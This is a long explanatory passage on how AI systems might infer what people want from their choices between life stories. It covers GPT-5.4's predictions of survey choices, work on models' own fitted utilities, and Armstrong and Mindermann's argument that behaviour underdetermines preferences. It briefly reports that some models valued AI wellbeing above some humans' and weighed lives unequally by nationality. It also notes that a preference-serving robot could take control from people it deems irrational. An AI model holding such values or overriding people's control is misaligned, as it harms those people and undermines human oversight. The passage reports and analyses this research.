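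Events after a person's death may also affect how people judge that person's life. *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* extends the work on endings to these events, and suggests that they act much like events at the end of life. Suppose that a year after Mia's death, millions of people discover her band's songs. A reader might now think that she had a better life, or even a happier one, although nothing she felt has changed. If people use "happy" in this way, an AI can't assume that their ratings of how happy a life was describe only how it felt.

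### Findings that hold across methods

Demographic categories explained little of the variation in what people wanted when Benjamin and colleagues asked about the 126 aspects, as in the early completed-life data. Men and women differed clearly on only one aspect, not feeling anxious, which women valued more. There were no systematic differences by income or education. Whether people had children made more difference, mainly to how they valued aspects to do with family. In the poverty question, the mean θ ranged from 0.68 to 0.75 across demographic groups.

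Family and health are also fairly consistently important across methods. Family came first both in the trade-offs and in Pew's open question, and family happiness helped to explain which jobs and homes people chose. Health ranked high in the trade-offs and highest among the students. The exchange rate between income and years of life is much less certain, since it differs more than tenfold between methods. The weight people give to happiness, status and length of life also depends heavily on how researchers ask.

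All of these studies used hypothetical questions, so their agreement can't rule out a bias that affects every survey. Benjamin and colleagues suggest finding real situations where people face the same trade-offs, at least for a few aspects of life. Without such a test, an AI has fairly good grounds to expect Anna to put her health before her status, but not to calculate how much extra pay would make up for losing a year of her life.

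## Can a language model predict which life people would choose?

Measuring even one trade-off between income and length of life took thousands of respondents, and no survey can cover every future that Anna might consider. Language models are much cheaper to query, and they are trained on novels, obituaries and online threads about career regret, which contain plenty of information about the lives people admire, envy or pity. Abdel Haq and colleagues therefore gave the pairs of life stories from their survey to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most advanced model when they wrote their paper in spring 2026, and compared its choices with people's.

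The revelation conjecture says that if researchers tell a language model to answer as a member of some population, its choices should carry information about what that population prefers. This doesn't require the model to understand anything. Researchers test the conjecture by estimating preferences from people's choices and then applying the same method to the model's choices. The weakest form requires only that the two estimates are not statistically independent, while the strongest requires them to be equal apart from sampling error. The conjecture could be true for Americans but not Indonesians, or for income but not hardship at work.

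Some choices are easy to predict, since any model that can handle language will rank winning the lottery above being assaulted. Sceptics think language models reproduce statistical patterns in text without representing preferences at all. They call them "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. Such a model might pick whichever story sounds more like a description of a good life, but it would have no particular reason to trade income against years of life at the rate people do, so trade-offs are a more informative test.

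A model could also pass because it had already read the answers. The researchers collected GPT-5.4's choices before they published the survey's results or stories, so it couldn't have learned from the survey which of the 28 lives people liked. During training, GPT-5.4 may have seen the 7% estimate from the 2024 talks, but that number would hardly help it choose between two particular stories.

### Predicting a person's choice

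The researchers told GPT-5.4 that it was an adult American, gave it nearly the same instructions as the human respondents, and labelled the two stories A and B. For direct choices, the model had to complete a sentence with a single letter. For reasoned choices, it could reason first, at a medium reasoning setting. The paper prints four summaries of the model's reasoning about Mia and Ryan. In all four it favours Ryan, mostly for his marriage, meaningful work, higher income and longer life.

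| Whose choice we use to predict a person's choice | Correlation | How often the two choices match |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's | 0.22 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4's, direct | 0.33 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4's, reasoned | 0.36 | 68% |

GPT-5.4 is better than a stranger at guessing which life Anna would pick, partly because its answers are less noisy. When the researchers repeated a question, people made the same choice 74% of the time, while GPT-5.4 did so 92% of the time when answering directly and 94% after reasoning. The calculation that gave a 30% rate of random answers for people gives 8.8% and 6.4% for GPT-5.4, respectively.

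We can work out how much of its advantage comes from this. Imagine a stranger whose preferences differ from Anna's as much as anyone's do, but who answers as consistently as GPT-5.4 does directly. The correlation between the two people's choices would be:

√0.489 × √0.832 × 0.444 = 0.28

The first two numbers under the root signs are the correlations between repeated answers, for people and for GPT-5.4, and 0.444 is the correlation between different people's preferences without noise. Consistency alone would raise the correlation from 0.22 to 0.28, about 60% of the way to 0.33. The rest of GPT-5.4's advantage comes from choosing what most people prefer. A stranger has unusual tastes on some pairs, which make her a worse guide to what other people want.

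### How often does it find the majority's choice?

If GPT-5.4 always picked the life that most people prefer, except for its usual number of random errors, its correlation with a person's choice would be 0.38. Abdel Haq and colleagues divide the actual correlation by this ceiling and call the result the majority-following rate. It is 86% for direct choices and 92% for reasoned ones. The standard errors are about 12 percentage points, so the true rate for direct choices could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 100%, and the difference between 86% and 92% is very weak evidence that the true rates differ.

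The appendix assumes that GPT-5.4 picks at random on the 14% of pairs outside the 86%, so it would get about half of them right by luck, not all of them wrong. Under this assumption, its intended choice matches the majority's on about 93% of pairs when it answers directly and 96% after reasoning. After allowing for random errors in its answers, the figures are 89% and 93%.

Other assumptions may make GPT-5.4 look better than it is. The researchers assume that it fails equally often on every pair, but it seems more likely to fail on pairs that divide people almost evenly, where picking the less popular life hardly lowers the correlation. If so, it fails more often than they estimate. The calculated success rate also depends on the estimate that 20% of people prefer the less popular life in an average pair. If that figure were 17%, the lowest consistent with the survey's correlations, the success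 rate for direct choices would fall from 86% to 77%.

### Does it make the same trade-offs?

A model could usually pick the more popular life and still be badly wrong about how much income people would give up for an extra year. The researchers therefore estimated how much income each of the 28 stories was worth, once from people's choices and once from GPT-5.4's, and fitted a line to the two sets of estimates. A slope of 1 would mean that when people value one story above another by some amount of income, GPT-5.4's choices imply the same difference on average.

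The slope was 1.00 for direct choices and 1.28 for reasoned ones, with standard errors of 0.21 and 0.28. People's valuations of the stories accounted for 84% of the variation in GPT-5.4's direct valuations, but only 58% in its reasoned ones. Neither slope differs significantly from 1, and the researchers think the exact match for direct choices is probably a coincidence. Still, the agreement is hard to explain if GPT-5.4 had learned only that long and prosperous lives are good, because these valuations hold income and age at death fixed, leaving only the marriages, careers, friendships and deaths in the stories.

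GPT-5.4 did less well on length of life. The value of a longer life, relative to income, was 44% higher in its direct choices than in people's choices, and 126% higher in its reasoned choices. The first gap falls just short of statistical significance, but the second is clearly significant. If the 7% estimate is right, someone earning $60,000 would give up about $5,000 a year to live to 81 instead of 80. The corresponding amount would be about $7,100 based on GPT-5.4's direct choices and about $10,700 based on its reasoned choices.

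Reasoning made GPT-5.4 better at predicting choices but worse at matching trade-offs. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps it pick out the most prominent features of a story, whereas weighing income against years may depend more on intuition. The four summaries about Mia and Ryan fit this explanation, but they cover only one pair and can't confirm it. They list his six extra years and higher income as advantages, with no discussion of how much either is worth.

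The researchers also tested six older or smaller OpenAI models. All of them predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, but they differed widely on the value of a longer life.

| Model | Correlation with a person's choice | Slope of story valuations | Value of a longer life, compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.26 | 0.90 | 72% lower |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.27 | 0.64 | 51% lower |
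| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 1.30 | 5% lower |
| o4-mini, reasoned | 0.30 | 1.12 | 21% higher |
| GPT-5.4, direct | 0.33 | 1.00 | 44% higher |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.33 | 1.02 | 31% lower |
| GPT-5.4, reasoned | 0.36 | 1.28 | 126% higher |
| o3, reasoned | 0.36 | 1.76 | 42% higher |

The models' highest estimate of the value of a longer life is about eight times their lowest. GPT-4o's estimate was closest to people's, although it was one of the worst models at predicting their choices. Without the human survey, we could not have known which estimate to trust.

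### Which story comes first

The order of the stories affected GPT-5.4 more than it affected people. When GPT-5.4 chose directly, the effect was five times as large as in people and in the opposite direction. When it reasoned first, the effect was 1.7 times as large and in the same direction. As with people, the order effect should hardly bias the estimated trade-offs, but it could make GPT-5.4 look more consistent than it is.

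In earlier tests on 2,500 pairs, the researchers measured the probability that GPT-4o assigned to each option. Labelling the stories 1 and 2, or X and Y, biased it towards one position more than the labels A and B did. Swapping the stories changed the probabilities by about 11 percentage points on average when GPT-4o gave one life at least 80%, and by about 28 points when it gave neither life more than 60%. So the order matters most for close decisions, where Anna is most likely to want advice. An AI could at least compare each pair in both orders and treat a reversal as a sign that it has no clear answer.

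### Preferences or shared biases?

Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether language models recover people's preferences or reproduce biases that look like preferences. If hurried respondents pick the longer life without reading the rest, a model that does the same will predict their choices well. Obituaries might also lead models to overestimate how much people value volunteer work, and survey respondents might overstate it to seem admirable. In both cases the model would agree with the survey even though both were wrong about what people want.

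Agreement also can't show whether people had their preferences before they read the stories. If Anna works out her answer on the spot, GPT-5.4 may still be good at predicting it, just as a good salesman can predict which of two descriptions of a car will appeal to a customer.

The researchers propose testing models on problems where people are known to make mistakes, for example problems that have a correct answer but that people often solve with a faulty rule of thumb. If a model made fewer of these mistakes than people did, it might also describe people's preferences more accurately than their own choices do. This result wouldn't necessarily carry over to life stories, where there is no correct answer to compare with.

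They also suggest using language models to study people we can't survey, such as earlier generations who left letters and diaries. The method would be most useful for these people, but we also have the least reason to trust it there. They cite a warning by Jens Ludwig and colleagues against replacing human data with a model's answers without checking those answers against people's actual responses.

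### What the average says about Anna

GPT-5.4 predicts people's choices almost as well as anyone could without knowing who is answering. After reasoning, it matches a random person's choice 68% of the time, while someone who always knew which life most people preferred would match it about 71% of the time. Someone who knew each person's own preference on every pair would match 85% of choices, missing only those where the person answered at random.

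The researchers told GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, sex, marital status and number of children, and in another version added the respondent's answers to eight questions about attitudes to things like long life, money, risk and hard work. The share of its choices that matched the respondents' stayed between 66% and 68%. GPT-5.4 did use the details, since its choices changed more than they did when the researchers asked the same questions again. But the changes brought its choices little or no closer to the respondents'. When it reasoned with all the details, its rate of random answers rose from 6% to 16%, and the slope of its story valuations fell from 1.28 to 0.41.

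One explanation the researchers offer is that much of the text language models learn from contains little information about who wrote it, so a model may not learn how people's characteristics relate to what they want. The researchers did not try giving GPT-5.4 some of a person's earlier choices, which would provide more direct information about her.

Describing the person in words doesn't guarantee coherent estimates either. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a model's estimates of someone's preferences about flights, apartment rentals and hotel rooms fit any single utility function measured in dollars. Suppose a model estimates that a direct flight is worth $500 to Anna and a flight with a stop is worth $380. If the direct flight costs $450 and the other costs $300, she would gain $50 from the first and $80 from the second, so she should take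 the one with a stop. If the model also predicts that she would choose the direct flight, at least one of its answers is wrong, provided her preferences do fit such a function. A model could pass this test and still be wrong about Anna, because its estimates could be consistent but fit someone else.

An estimate of the average American's preferences is still a useful starting point that an AI could revise as it learned about Anna. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest a similar use of model estimates in statistics. But an AI with only a few of her answers could stay too close to the average. If Anna belonged to a minority who preferred Mia's life to Ryan's, it might treat her answer as a mistake.

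### What models choose when nobody gives them a role

The researchers had GPT-5.4 answer as an American adult. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead asked language models which outcomes they themselves preferred. Each question described two observations about the world, such as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property, and the model had to answer A or B to indicate which implied state of the world it would prefer. They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and used the answers to estimate how often the model would choose each outcome.

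They then gave every outcome x a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that this formula fits the answers as well as possible:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in utility into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. Circular preferences, such as choosing x over y, y over z, and z over x, would fit badly. The fit was better for more capable models, which Mazeika and colleagues take as evidence that models develop coherent value systems as they grow.

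Some of these values were alarming. The fitted utilities implied that models would trade two lives in Norway for one in Tanzania, and that they valued the wellbeing of AIs above that of some humans. Arctotherium's *frontier llm race sex exchange rates* later used a similar method. According to its accompanying summary, GPT-4o valued Nigerian lives most and American lives least among eleven nationalities, at a ratio of roughly 20 to 1.

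A large ratio like this can mean either that a model's choices strongly favour one nationality or that they depend little on the number of people saved. The researchers described the utility of saving N people from a country as a × ln(N) + b. Suppose a is the same for two countries and b differs by 1.5. If a is 1.5, one life in the favoured country is worth e¹, or about 2.7, lives in the other. If a is 0.5, it is worth e³, or about 20.

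One critic who reran the experiment argued that the question had asked models about news rather than about the value of lives. News that someone survived malaria is more worrying from the United States than from Nigeria, because it suggests that malaria may be spreading in the United States. A model could therefore prefer the news from Nigeria without valuing Nigerians more. When the critic specified that exactly one of the two groups would be saved, the gaps between countries became much smaller. Mantas Mazeika, the lead author, replied that terminal illness, which the actual question mentioned, occurs everywhere, and that specifying people "who would otherwise die" made little difference. They did not settle whether the question behind the published ranking included those words.

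Forcing a model to choose is another problem. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) had GPT-4o rate similar comparisons on a scale, with and without a neutral midpoint. GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally across nationalities when the scale had a midpoint, but a ranking of countries appeared when it didn't. Mazeika and his co-authors asked each question in both orders, which partly addresses this problem. If a model with no preference always answers A, the two orders cancel out and the result counts as indifference. But this would not remove a slight, steady tendency to favour one country when forced to choose, which the logarithmic formula can turn into a large ratio.

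Mazeika also reported that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. A commenter on *frontier llm race sex exchange rates* went further, concluding that reasoning removes the effect entirely, and argued that any AI actually deciding who lives would reason about it. That argument is a good reason to worry less about the original ratios. But reasoning moved GPT-5.4's valuation of long life further from people's, so we can't assume that reasoned answers are always better.

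If a model's fitted utilities worked like a person's goals, we might expect the model to try harder when an outcome it ranks highly is at stake. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested this with outcomes that included saving people of various nationalities and religions. In 8,400 blind comparisons of the quality of models' work, work linked to higher-utility outcomes had no significant advantage. More than half of the comparisons were ties, so the test may have missed small differences in effort. The result counts against treating the utilities as motives, but a model could still favour some lives over others when asked to judge between them.

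Mazeika and colleagues propose changing a model's utilities directly, and to demonstrate this they trained one to match the preferences of a simulated citizen assembly. Another language model played the citizens, using profiles drawn from census data that included age, occupation, income and marital status. Adding such details did little to help GPT-5.4 predict what real people chose, so a simulated assembly might well vote differently from the people it is supposed to represent.

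## Why are choices not enough to show what someone wants?

A language model can predict which life someone will choose without knowing whether she wants it, and more accurate predictions would not solve this problem. Suppose an AI could predict everything Anna would do in any situation, including every choice between described lives. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that even this AI could not work out what she wants unless its designers gave it assumptions beyond a general preference for simple explanations.

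### One choice and three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner. Anna's reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much she wants to take it. Her planner p turns these wants into behaviour, so it includes her skill at getting what she wants, her biases and her bad habits. Her policy π is what she does in each situation. A planner and a reward function explain Anna's behaviour if p(R) = π, which means someone with those wants and that way of pursuing them would do exactly what Anna does.

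Suppose Anna chooses to earn $80,000 a year and die at 70 rather than earn $60,000 and die at 80. At least three explanations fit her choice.

| Explanation | Reward for the richer, shorter life | Reward for the poorer, longer life | Planner | Life a helpful AI would give her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants it and chooses competently | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward | Richer, shorter |
| She reliably picks what she does not want | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward | Poorer, longer |
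| She wants nothing and follows a rule | 0 | 0 | Takes the higher income, whatever the rewards | Either |

The explanation that Anna reliably picks what she doesn't want predicts her choice just as well as the explanation that she is competent, even though it sounds absurd. Watching her make more choices doesn't rule out any of the three explanations, because each can be extended to cover them. If she is competent, she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for anything else. If she is reliably wrong, she gets −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. If she wants nothing, the planner is her whole policy, a very long list of rules that she follows regardless of the rewards.

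Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because for any reward function R and any behaviour π, there is a planner that ignores R and always produces π. So everything Anna does is compatible with her wanting only to collect cowboy boots and being very bad at it.

Researchers already knew that behaviour doesn't fully determine a reward function. It doesn't fix the function's scale, but this is harmless, as it is for utility functions. Behaviour in one environment can also fit several reward functions, though an AI could narrow these down by watching a perfectly rational person in enough other environments. However, the ambiguity between planners and rewards remains even after the AI has seen behaviour in every environment, so the unlimited data that ambitious value learning allows would not remove it.

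*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares these rival explanations to two physical theories that make the same predictions. A physicist could use either theory, so it would make no practical difference which was true. Which explanation is true does matter to Anna, because an AI that acts for her has to give her one life or the other. If it gives her the richer, shorter life when her rewards are −1 for that life and 1 for the longer one, she loses 2 points, the most she could lose. If her rewards are the other way round, giving her the longer life causes the same loss. Tossing a coin would limit her expected loss to 1, and no other strategy could guarantee a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, which is that whatever an AI does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible.

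### Why the simplest explanation need not be the right one

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. Any explanation of Anna contains her policy, because a program can recover the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. An explanation therefore can't be much simpler than the policy itself.
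2. A program that already has her policy needs only a few more lines to produce any of the three explanations above. For example, it can give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and add a planner that picks the highest reward.
3. All three explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

Suppose the shortest program for Anna's policy is 1,000,000 bits long, and each of these conversions takes another 100 bits. Then no explanation can be shorter than 999,900 bits, and each of the three takes at most about 1,000,100 bits, so the AI has almost no reason to prefer one of them for its simplicity.

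Applied to her whole life, the explanation that Anna is competent implies that she wanted to miss her train and forget her sister's birthday. An AI that believed this could not improve on anything she did. A reasonable explanation would include both her wants and her mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann think it would be much more complex than the other three. It would have to state how strong each of her biases is and when it operates, including, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, and one person may change her mind about it after hearing an argument. The explanation would have to settle all of these questions, which her policy leaves open.

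This part of the argument is a conjecture, and someone might still find a compact theory of human error. Even then, the problem would remain, because every reasonable explanation has an opposite that fits the same behaviour. If we reverse all of Anna's rewards, and have the planner reverse them again before using them, we describe a person who wants the opposite but behaves exactly the same. The reversal takes very little extra code. So even if the AI found the right explanation, it could not use simplicity to decide whether to give Anna what she wants or what she most wants to avoid.

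Complexity also depends on the programming language. A designer could invent a language in which the sensible explanation of Anna is a single character and all the others are very long, but the designer would need to know the sensible explanation already. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures of complexity that include a program's running time, and reach much the same result.

### Assumptions that would rule out the wrong explanations

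People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as evidence that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Even a weak assumption, such as "people usually want to live longer if nothing else changes", rules out many mirror images. But we cannot work out from it how many years Anna would give up for $20,000 a year.

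The most common assumption in machine learning is noisy rationality, which means that people choose each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. They usually pick the better option but sometimes pick the worse one. If Anna chose the richer, shorter life 75% of the time, or three times as often as the alternative, its value to her would be higher by ln(3), or about 1.1. This assumption rules out a person who reliably picks what she doesn't want, because better options are always more likely to be chosen. It also rules out someone who wants nothing but always takes the higher income, because two options of equal value should each be chosen half the time. The model behind the completed-life survey similarly assumes that people follow their preferences except when they answer at random.

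But many mistakes are systematic. If Anna always expects too much from money, a program that assumes noisy rationality, meaning that people's mistakes are random, will interpret her error as a strong desire for money. Some researchers therefore build in particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and have a program infer these together with a person's goals. This works only for biases the researchers have thought of. Dai's two-stage proposal assumes instead that we can trust what people say about how they want their lives to go.

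Another possibility is to look at how someone reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is betting as if he had that pair. Alice stays in. She may want Bob's money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win big, and believe, based on his manner, that he will. The two goals are opposites in this hand, yet they lead to the same action. If we could see that she estimated her chances from the cards and stayed in because they were good, we would conclude that she wanted money. But to see this in a human brain, we would first have to know which brain activity represents the cards, and that requires assumptions too. Armstrong later developed this approach into a research agenda based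 on people's mental models.

Getting these assumptions wrong could be harmful. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot that served people's preferences as well as possible would take control away from anyone it considered irrational.

Experiments can't fully avoid this problem, because what people do in an experiment is also behaviour. But researchers can change the conditions in which people choose, and then assume that answers given under better conditions are closer to what people want. Two studies have done this, one by showing people their own inconsistencies and the other by giving them facts about income.

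### Showing people their inconsistent choices

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investments for retirement. Each investment determined how much they could spend every year from age 65 on. At 35 they could choose a safe investment or a risky one, and the risky one led to another choice at 50. The researchers presented the same decisions in seven ways. For example, one version might show two coin tosses in a row and another the resulting 25% chance. According to expected utility theory, students should choose the same investment in both.

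The researchers then showed students pairs of their own conflicting choices and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations. Students could change either choice, both or neither. When their choices were circular, they could rank the options or decline to. The researchers also included some consistent pairs to test whether students would change their answers just because someone had asked.

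The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46% of their inconsistent pairs but only 1.9% of their consistent ones. The table shows how often these students broke various principles, as a share of the times they could have.

| Type of violation | Start of first session | End of second session |
|---|---|---|
| Circular choices | 38.1% | 5.3% |
| Other inconsistencies, on average | 22.4% | 8.4% |
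| Choosing differently when two stages of chance become one | 26.1% | 8.9% |
| Choosing differently at 50 when the plan also includes turning down a safe investment at 35 | 13.9% | 14.2% |

Benjamin and colleagues conclude that most of the original violations were mistakes. The exception is the last row, where reconsidering made no difference. Some students may really care about the safe income they gave up, even though they can no longer have it. A simple theory of this kind predicts that giving up a safe income makes people take more risks, but when the researchers tested it, about as many students became more cautious as bolder.

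The conclusion assumes that a revised choice is better because the student made it after more thought. The researchers accept that they have not validated this. Their best evidence is that students' final choices in the two sessions matched 72.2% of the time, compared with 68.1% for their initial choices. There would be less reason to expect this increase if students had only been tidying up their answers, but the increase is small.

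Students may also have tried to please the researchers. They read in the instructions that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other in another, and the researchers later thought the word "but" might suggest an error. Only about 1% of the reasons students gave for revising were that they had chosen what they thought the researchers wanted, though people may not admit or even notice doing this.

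Students said they had made a mistake 45.7% of the time, but 38.4% of the time they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. The researchers interpret this as students coming to understand their preferences better, but we would expect the same answer if the questions had helped to create those preferences. When students' choices went in a circle and they declined to rank the options, the most common reason was that they didn't know which they preferred (45.6%). They said the options were equally good only 15% of the time. So at least some of the remaining violations may come from partly formed preferences rather than from mistakes.

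When a person's choice conflicts with a principle, they can change the choice, but they can also give up the principle. Benjamin and colleagues describe an experiment by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck in which people first selected rules for making decisions and then saw where their own choices broke those rules. They changed the choice 47% of the time, dropped the rule 13% of the time, and left the conflict in place 37% of the time. In an older experiment by Slovic and Tversky, participants found the argument against one principle of expected utility theory more convincing than the argument for it, although most of them had followed the principle in one of the two problems. A researcher who counts a revision as a correction only when it brings the choice into line with the principle assumes that the principle is right.

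An AI could use this procedure with life stories. If Anna chose Mia's life when Mia's story came first and Ryan's when his came first, the AI could show her both answers, and she would probably agree that the order shouldn't matter. It would be harder to know what to do if her preferences between Ryan's, Mia's and Carl's lives were circular and she had a good reason for each preference.

### Telling people what income does for satisfaction

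People can choose consistently and still be wrong about the facts. Anna may choose the richer, shorter life because she expects the money to make her much more satisfied. Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião tested whether people overestimate how much money increases satisfaction, and whether correcting them changes their choices, in *Is Money Overrated?* (2026). They recruited about 3,000 Americans online and analysed the answers of 2,775.

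Respondents rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 100, then predicted how it would change over the next 12 months if their income unexpectedly rose by 20%. To give them a sense of the scale, the researchers told them that getting married adds about 4.6 points and becoming unemployed takes away about 5.2. On average, respondents expected the extra income to raise their own satisfaction by 6.8 points and an average person's by 5.2.

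The researchers compared these predictions with a benchmark of about 1 point. The benchmark comes partly from a large American survey, in which people with 20% more income were about 1 point more satisfied. Something other than income could explain that difference, but a study of lottery winners, whose prizes were random, gave a similar estimate.

Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião attribute the gap to people not noticing that they get used to having more money. In their model, a lasting rise in income first increases satisfaction by (1 + θ) × β, and the increase shrinks to β as the person gets used to it. If β is 1 and θ is 4, she gains 5 points at first and keeps only 1. Someone who remembers how good her last pay rise felt, but not how the feeling faded, will expect 5 points from the next one.

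About half of the respondents, chosen at random, then read a short summary of the evidence. Afterwards they expected a 20% rise in their own income to add 4.2 points, compared with 7.0 among those who hadn't read it. About a third of the effect on beliefs remained a month later.

Reading the summary of the evidence also made people slightly less inclined to choose higher pay. In one scenario, respondents chose between a job like their own and one with 20% higher pay but 20% longer hours. Those who had read the summary were 0.089 standard deviations less willing to take the better-paid job. The effects were similar in size when higher pay came with a longer commute or less sleep, but not all of them were statistically significant.

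The researchers also asked about real decisions people were facing. An AI interviewer discussed each decision with the respondent and summarised it as a choice between two options. One person was choosing between a career in law and the circus, and another was considering delaying cancer treatment to avoid losing income. The summary of the evidence seemed to move these choices in the same direction, though the estimate was imprecise. A month later, 71.5% of respondents had made their decision, and 74.3% of these had chosen the option they preferred in the first survey. So people's stated preferences about their own near future can predict their real choices fairly well.

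Concluding that people who changed their answers had been mistaken about money requires several assumptions. The benchmark describes an average person, so it can't show that any particular respondent was wrong about herself. The researchers acknowledge that even calling the respondents' average belief about themselves biased takes another assumption. The question also covered the next 12 months, but the lottery study followed winners for many years. If people take more than a year to get used to a higher income, some of the apparent error could be a correct prediction of how they will feel at first.

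Interpreting a choice also requires an assumption about what the person is trying to get. Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião treat satisfaction as possibly one of many things people want, so someone who takes the better-paid job after reading the evidence isn't necessarily making a mistake.

The richer life would give Anna a third more income. If she expects 6.8 points of satisfaction from each 20% rise, and equal percentage rises count equally, she would expect to be about 10.7 points more satisfied. The benchmark implies a gain of about 1.6 points. If she switches to the longer life when an AI tells her this, her first choice probably depended on a false belief. If she still chooses the richer life, she may want the money for something other than her own satisfaction, such as her mother's care, or she may not believe that the average applies to her. The AI would have to ask her which it is.

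## How could an AI complete partly formed preferences without inventing them?

When an AI asks Anna what she wants, she may not have an answer. Suppose she prefers a longer life to a shorter one, and living near her family to living far away, if nothing else changes. Of the four possible combinations, the best is a long life near her family and the worst is a short life far away. But her preferences don't settle whether a long life far away is better than a shorter one near her family, and she has never thought about it. This comparison would matter if a hospital abroad offered her a job without night shifts, which would probably add years to her life.

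Stuart Armstrong, who showed with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants, published a research agenda for filling such gaps in 2019. He wanted to combine all the preferences a person has at about one moment into a single utility function. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), which introduces an interview with him, describes the agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring and people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method of combining preferences. Armstrong thought there was at least a 10% chance that this could lead to safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of the ideas would be very useful for other methods.

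### From mental models to a utility function

Armstrong looks for preferences in people's mental models. He defines a partial preference as one that contrasts two situations in one respect and holds everything else constant. Examples are "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)" and not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of being mugged. He acknowledges that counting these features of the brain as preferences is an assumption that nothing in nature forces us to make.

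1. The AI finds a person's partial preferences and how strong each one is, which Armstrong calls its weight. To do this it must work out what in her brain stands for "I" or "rich". Armstrong suggests testing which internal variables predict the corresponding facts about the world.
2. The AI works out what she would prefer in situations she isn't currently thinking about, using short hypothetical questions.
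3. It sorts the preferences. Some are about the world, some are about the person's own identity, and some, called meta-preferences, are about which preferences to have. Wanting to understand black holes oneself, for example, is different from wanting somebody to understand them.
4. It groups similar preferences and extends each group to all possible worlds. A fear of being mugged might become a dislike of violence and theft everywhere.
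5. It uses the meta-preferences to raise or lower the weights of the other preferences, and combines everything into one utility function.

Suppose Anna's preference for higher status has a weight of 1 and her preference for living near her family has a weight of 5. She also wishes, with a weight of 2, that she cared less about both. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong applies the agenda to an imaginary sorting robot. A meta-preference like Anna's reduces the weights of the preferences it opposes in that model, but not below zero. By the same rule, Anna's preference for status would disappear, but her preference for living near her family would only fall from 5 to 3, so a vague wish to be a different sort of person can't cancel a strong attachment.

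Armstrong also suggests that identity preferences may need to be combined differently, because they seem more fragile. Suppose Anna wants to be both a good nurse and a good daughter, and we score each from 0 to 10. A life with 9 and 1 beats a life with 4 and 4 if we add the scores, but loses if we compare only the lower score in each life. Armstrong suggests using a smoothed version of the lower score, so that success in one role can't easily make up for failure in the other.

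The AI would also correct for false beliefs. If a woman wants to date a particular man only because she thinks it would make her happy and respected, the AI should record her wish for happiness and respect, and steer her away from him if she is wrong. The same goes for someone who wants a higher income only because they wrongly expect it to bring satisfaction.

### Questions that change a person as little as possible

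People have very few of their preferences in mind at any moment. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong borrows Wei Dai's comparison to translators, who know much about a language that they can't list on request but can use as soon as they see a sentence. A short question may bring out a preference in the same way.

Armstrong represents a person's judgements as a function J that compares two kinds of situation. If Anna prefers being near her family to being far away with a strength of 3, then J(near family, far away) = 3, and J(far away, near family) must be −3. J is a partial function, so it has no value for many pairs. For Anna, one such pair is a long life far away and a short life near her family.

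A one-step hypothetical is a brief question or event that leads a person to imagine a situation and judge it. Her reaction counts even if she says nothing. To avoid changing her, the question must be short and the first of its kind in some period, perhaps a week. An AI can therefore ask Anna only one such question a week, and would have to estimate how she would have reacted to all the others. Armstrong accepts that the complete set of reactions can't be observed and calls it a highly idealised object. By his standard, even the completed-life survey changed people too much, because they read six pairs of stories in a row.

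Most choices between life stories also aren't partial preferences in Armstrong's sense. He gives the example of ten firefighters who could save a famous relic from a burning cathedral, with a 10% chance that they would all die. Someone might think about the value of old objects, the feelings of religious people, and the risks that firefighters accept before reaching a verdict. Armstrong would have the AI collect the separate preferences that came up along the way, but not the verdict itself. If Anna chooses between Mia's and Ryan's lives after weighing the music, the marriage and the six extra years, her choice is a verdict of the same kind.

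One reader asked whether these questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice that they later rationalise. Armstrong answered "a bit of both". He expected answers to unfamiliar questions, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights, to depend more on phrasing and timing than answers to ordinary ones do. But he didn't expect them to be random, and he thought the pattern of contradictions would be informative. If Anna chooses the long life when the AI mentions night shifts and the short one when it mentions her mother, the AI has learned that both matter to her, but not how she ranks the two lives.

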